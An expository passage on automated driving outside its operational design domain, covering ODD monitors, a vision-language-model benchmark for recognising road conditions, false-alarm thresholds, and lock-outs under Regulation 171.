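A real benefit could also have escaped detection. Each combination of display and lighting had only six drivers, and the study had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. The effects of the surroundings were large enough to see. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start, and about 0.6 seconds earlier by day than at night. (The paper's discussion credits drivers with greater awareness at night, but its own results show less.)

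Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures, and windscreen displays helped drivers during malfunctions. But the yellow icon that Manser and colleagues tested made no measurable difference to understanding or trust, perhaps because it didn't show what the car had missed or where.

Leaves covering lane lines pose a harder problem for a display than pedestrians do. Software draws no box around a pedestrian it misses, but when it loses the lane lines, it may still draw two neat lines where lanes usually are, as one detector did in the snow simulations. A display could show the difference by drawing detected paint as a solid line and an estimated lane as a dashed one, if the software can tell them apart.

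### How a monitor checks the ODD

An *ODD monitor* is software that checks whether a car is still in the conditions it was designed for. A typical monitor works in three steps:

1. Developers turn the operational design domain (ODD) into a list of conditions with permitted values, such as "motorway" or "visible lane markings".
2. While the car drives, the software finds the current value of each condition. It might take the road type from a map, the time from a clock and the state of the markings from a camera.
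3. If any value falls outside the permitted range, the system refuses to switch on. If it is already driving, it alerts the driver or starts a fallback, such as slowing to a stop.

Road type is easy to check because it rarely changes, but leaf cover can change overnight, so the monitor has to recognise it from images. Developers would normally have to train a detector for each such condition. Ünal and colleagues tested whether general-purpose vision-language models could recognise these conditions without special training. They collected ten images of each of 232 conditions, including road markings, weather and surface damage, and asked the models to name the conditions shown. Because each image had only one correct label, this test measured missed conditions but not false alarms. A second test, on a public collection of street scenes with fewer and simpler categories, measured both.

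| Model | Conditions recognised, first test | Conditions recognised, second test | Reports that were correct, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 98% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 91% | 80% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 94% | 46% |

Even the best model missed 27% of the conditions in the first test, although Ünal and colleagues had chosen clear images, mostly taken in daylight. They consider this miss rate too high for a monitor that works alone in a car, since a missed condition could let the system run where it isn't safe. They suggest using the models offline, where people can catch some of the errors, for example to check a route before opening it to a fleet. All four models are now old, and current ones may well miss fewer conditions.

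The instructions strongly affected how many conditions GPT-4o recognised. It recognised 40% when given one long list of labels, and 73% when the team split the task among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for markings, and told each to reason step by step. Asking the model to recheck its answers lowered the result to 36%. Asking it to identify the type of road first, and then choose from conditions that fit that type, lowered it to 22%, because a mistake about the road ruled out the right answer. A monitor that classifies a scene as "summer, suburban street" before it checks for hazards could miss leaves in the same way.

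A car's camera takes many images of the same road, but a model that doesn't recognise flattened wet leaves in one image probably won't recognise them in the next two either. If a monitor missed leaf cover in 27% of images at random, it would miss it in three consecutive images only 2% of the time (0.27³ ≈ 0.02). In the worst case, where it misses the leaves in either all three images or none, that figure stays at 27%.

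### Missed warnings and false alarms

Checking more conditions produces more false alarms. If a monitor checks 40 conditions and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per trip, about 33% of trips with nothing wrong will produce at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33).

Developers can choose where to set the balance. Let p be the probability that the road is outside the ODD, given what the sensors show. If a missed warning costs M and a false alarm costs F, a warning is worth giving when

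p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the monitor should warn whenever the probability exceeds 1%.

The right threshold also depends on what the car does next. A line of text on the display barely burdens the driver, but Ünal and colleagues point out that a needless fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard. If an unnecessary stop is 33 times as bad as an unnecessary message, and a miss is still 99 times as bad, the car should stop only when the probability exceeds 25%. A car could therefore show a message at 1%, sound a chime at 10%, and stop or hand over control at 25%.

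The formula leaves out how drivers react to repeated false alarms. In the invented example of a fog detector for Tesla's degradation detection, the sensitive setting caught 95 of every 100 dangerous minutes, but only 9% of its alerts were correct. The stricter setting caught 70, and 41% of its alerts were correct. If drivers responded to 30% of alerts from the first and 80% from the second, they would act in about 29 of every 100 dangerous minutes with the sensitive setting and 56 with the stricter one. The stricter setting would then prevent more crashes, even though it misses more dangerous minutes.

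That result depends entirely on the response rates, which a carmaker could measure from its own cars. Without them, the share of dangerous minutes a detector catches is weak evidence of how much it helps.

### Making the system refuse to run

If drivers forget rare limits, fail to act on the ones they remember and ignore frequent warnings, carmakers could use a *lock-out* instead of relying on drivers to keep within the limits. A system with a lock-out cannot be switched on outside its limits. If the car goes beyond them while the system is on, the system hands control to the driver or stops the car.

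Regulation 171 already requires a version of this for partial automation. The system may not start assisting if it has detected that it is outside its boundaries. If it detects that it has exceeded one while assisting, it must notify the driver immediately and stop assisting in a way the driver can control. It must also warn the driver in good time when it detects a boundary ahead. But a car that doesn't detect the leaves can legally keep steering over them, as long as the maker has satisfied the authority about any declared boundary the system can't detect.

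A lock-out doesn't have to be perfect to beat a warning in a manual. Suppose it catches a share d of the dangerous stretches, and drivers fail to act on a share f of those it misses. The share that nobody handles is then

(1 − d) × f

If a lock-out caught 90% of dangerous stretches, and drivers became so complacent that they failed on half of the rest, only 5% would go unhandled. By comparison, 28% of Volvo's instructed drivers hit the obstacle. Even if drivers never acted, a lock-out that caught more than 72% of dangerous stretches would leave fewer than 28% unhandled, and the best vision-language models recognised about 72% of conditions. Neither Volvo's figure nor the models' comes from ordinary driving, so the match only suggests that a mediocre monitor could do about as well as instructed drivers.

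The calculation assumes that the lock-out itself does no harm. A system that stops steering halfway round a bend may be more dangerous than one that keeps steering by a rough estimate of the lane. Patchy leaf cover makes this worse, since the steering could switch off and on every few seconds. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to prevent such rapid switching. It also allows for bad weather or different tyres reducing how hard a car can corner, but lane keeping must not switch off for that reason.

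Lock-outs could also make the remaining failures harder to notice. Drivers may reasonably assume that a road is suitable if the system runs there, and they will usually be right. The remaining failures will be those the monitor can't detect, so they will come without warning to drivers who have had little practice. The carmaker would therefore still need a manual to explain that the lock-out covers only conditions the monitor can detect.

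Needless refusals also take away a convenience that people have paid for, and some safety if the system drives better than they do on clear roads. This is most obvious with simple lock-outs based on a map and a calendar, which don't have to recognise leaves. If leaves hide the lines on a wooded street for 10 of the 61 days in October and November, blocking the street for the whole period gives up 51 good days to avoid 10 bad ones. A driver loses little by steering for a few minutes, but a driverless taxi company might have to stop serving the street, so it has more reason to send a car each morning to check whether the lines are visible.

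The same choice arises in medicine. A supplier could lock a sepsis model until a hospital had tested it on its own patients, so that no doctor relied on figures from other hospitals. But a small hospital could need years to collect enough cases, and in the meantime the model would give no alerts about its patients. Similar small hospitals could shorten the wait by pooling their results, or a hospital could run the model without showing doctors its alerts and unlock it in stages as evidence came in.
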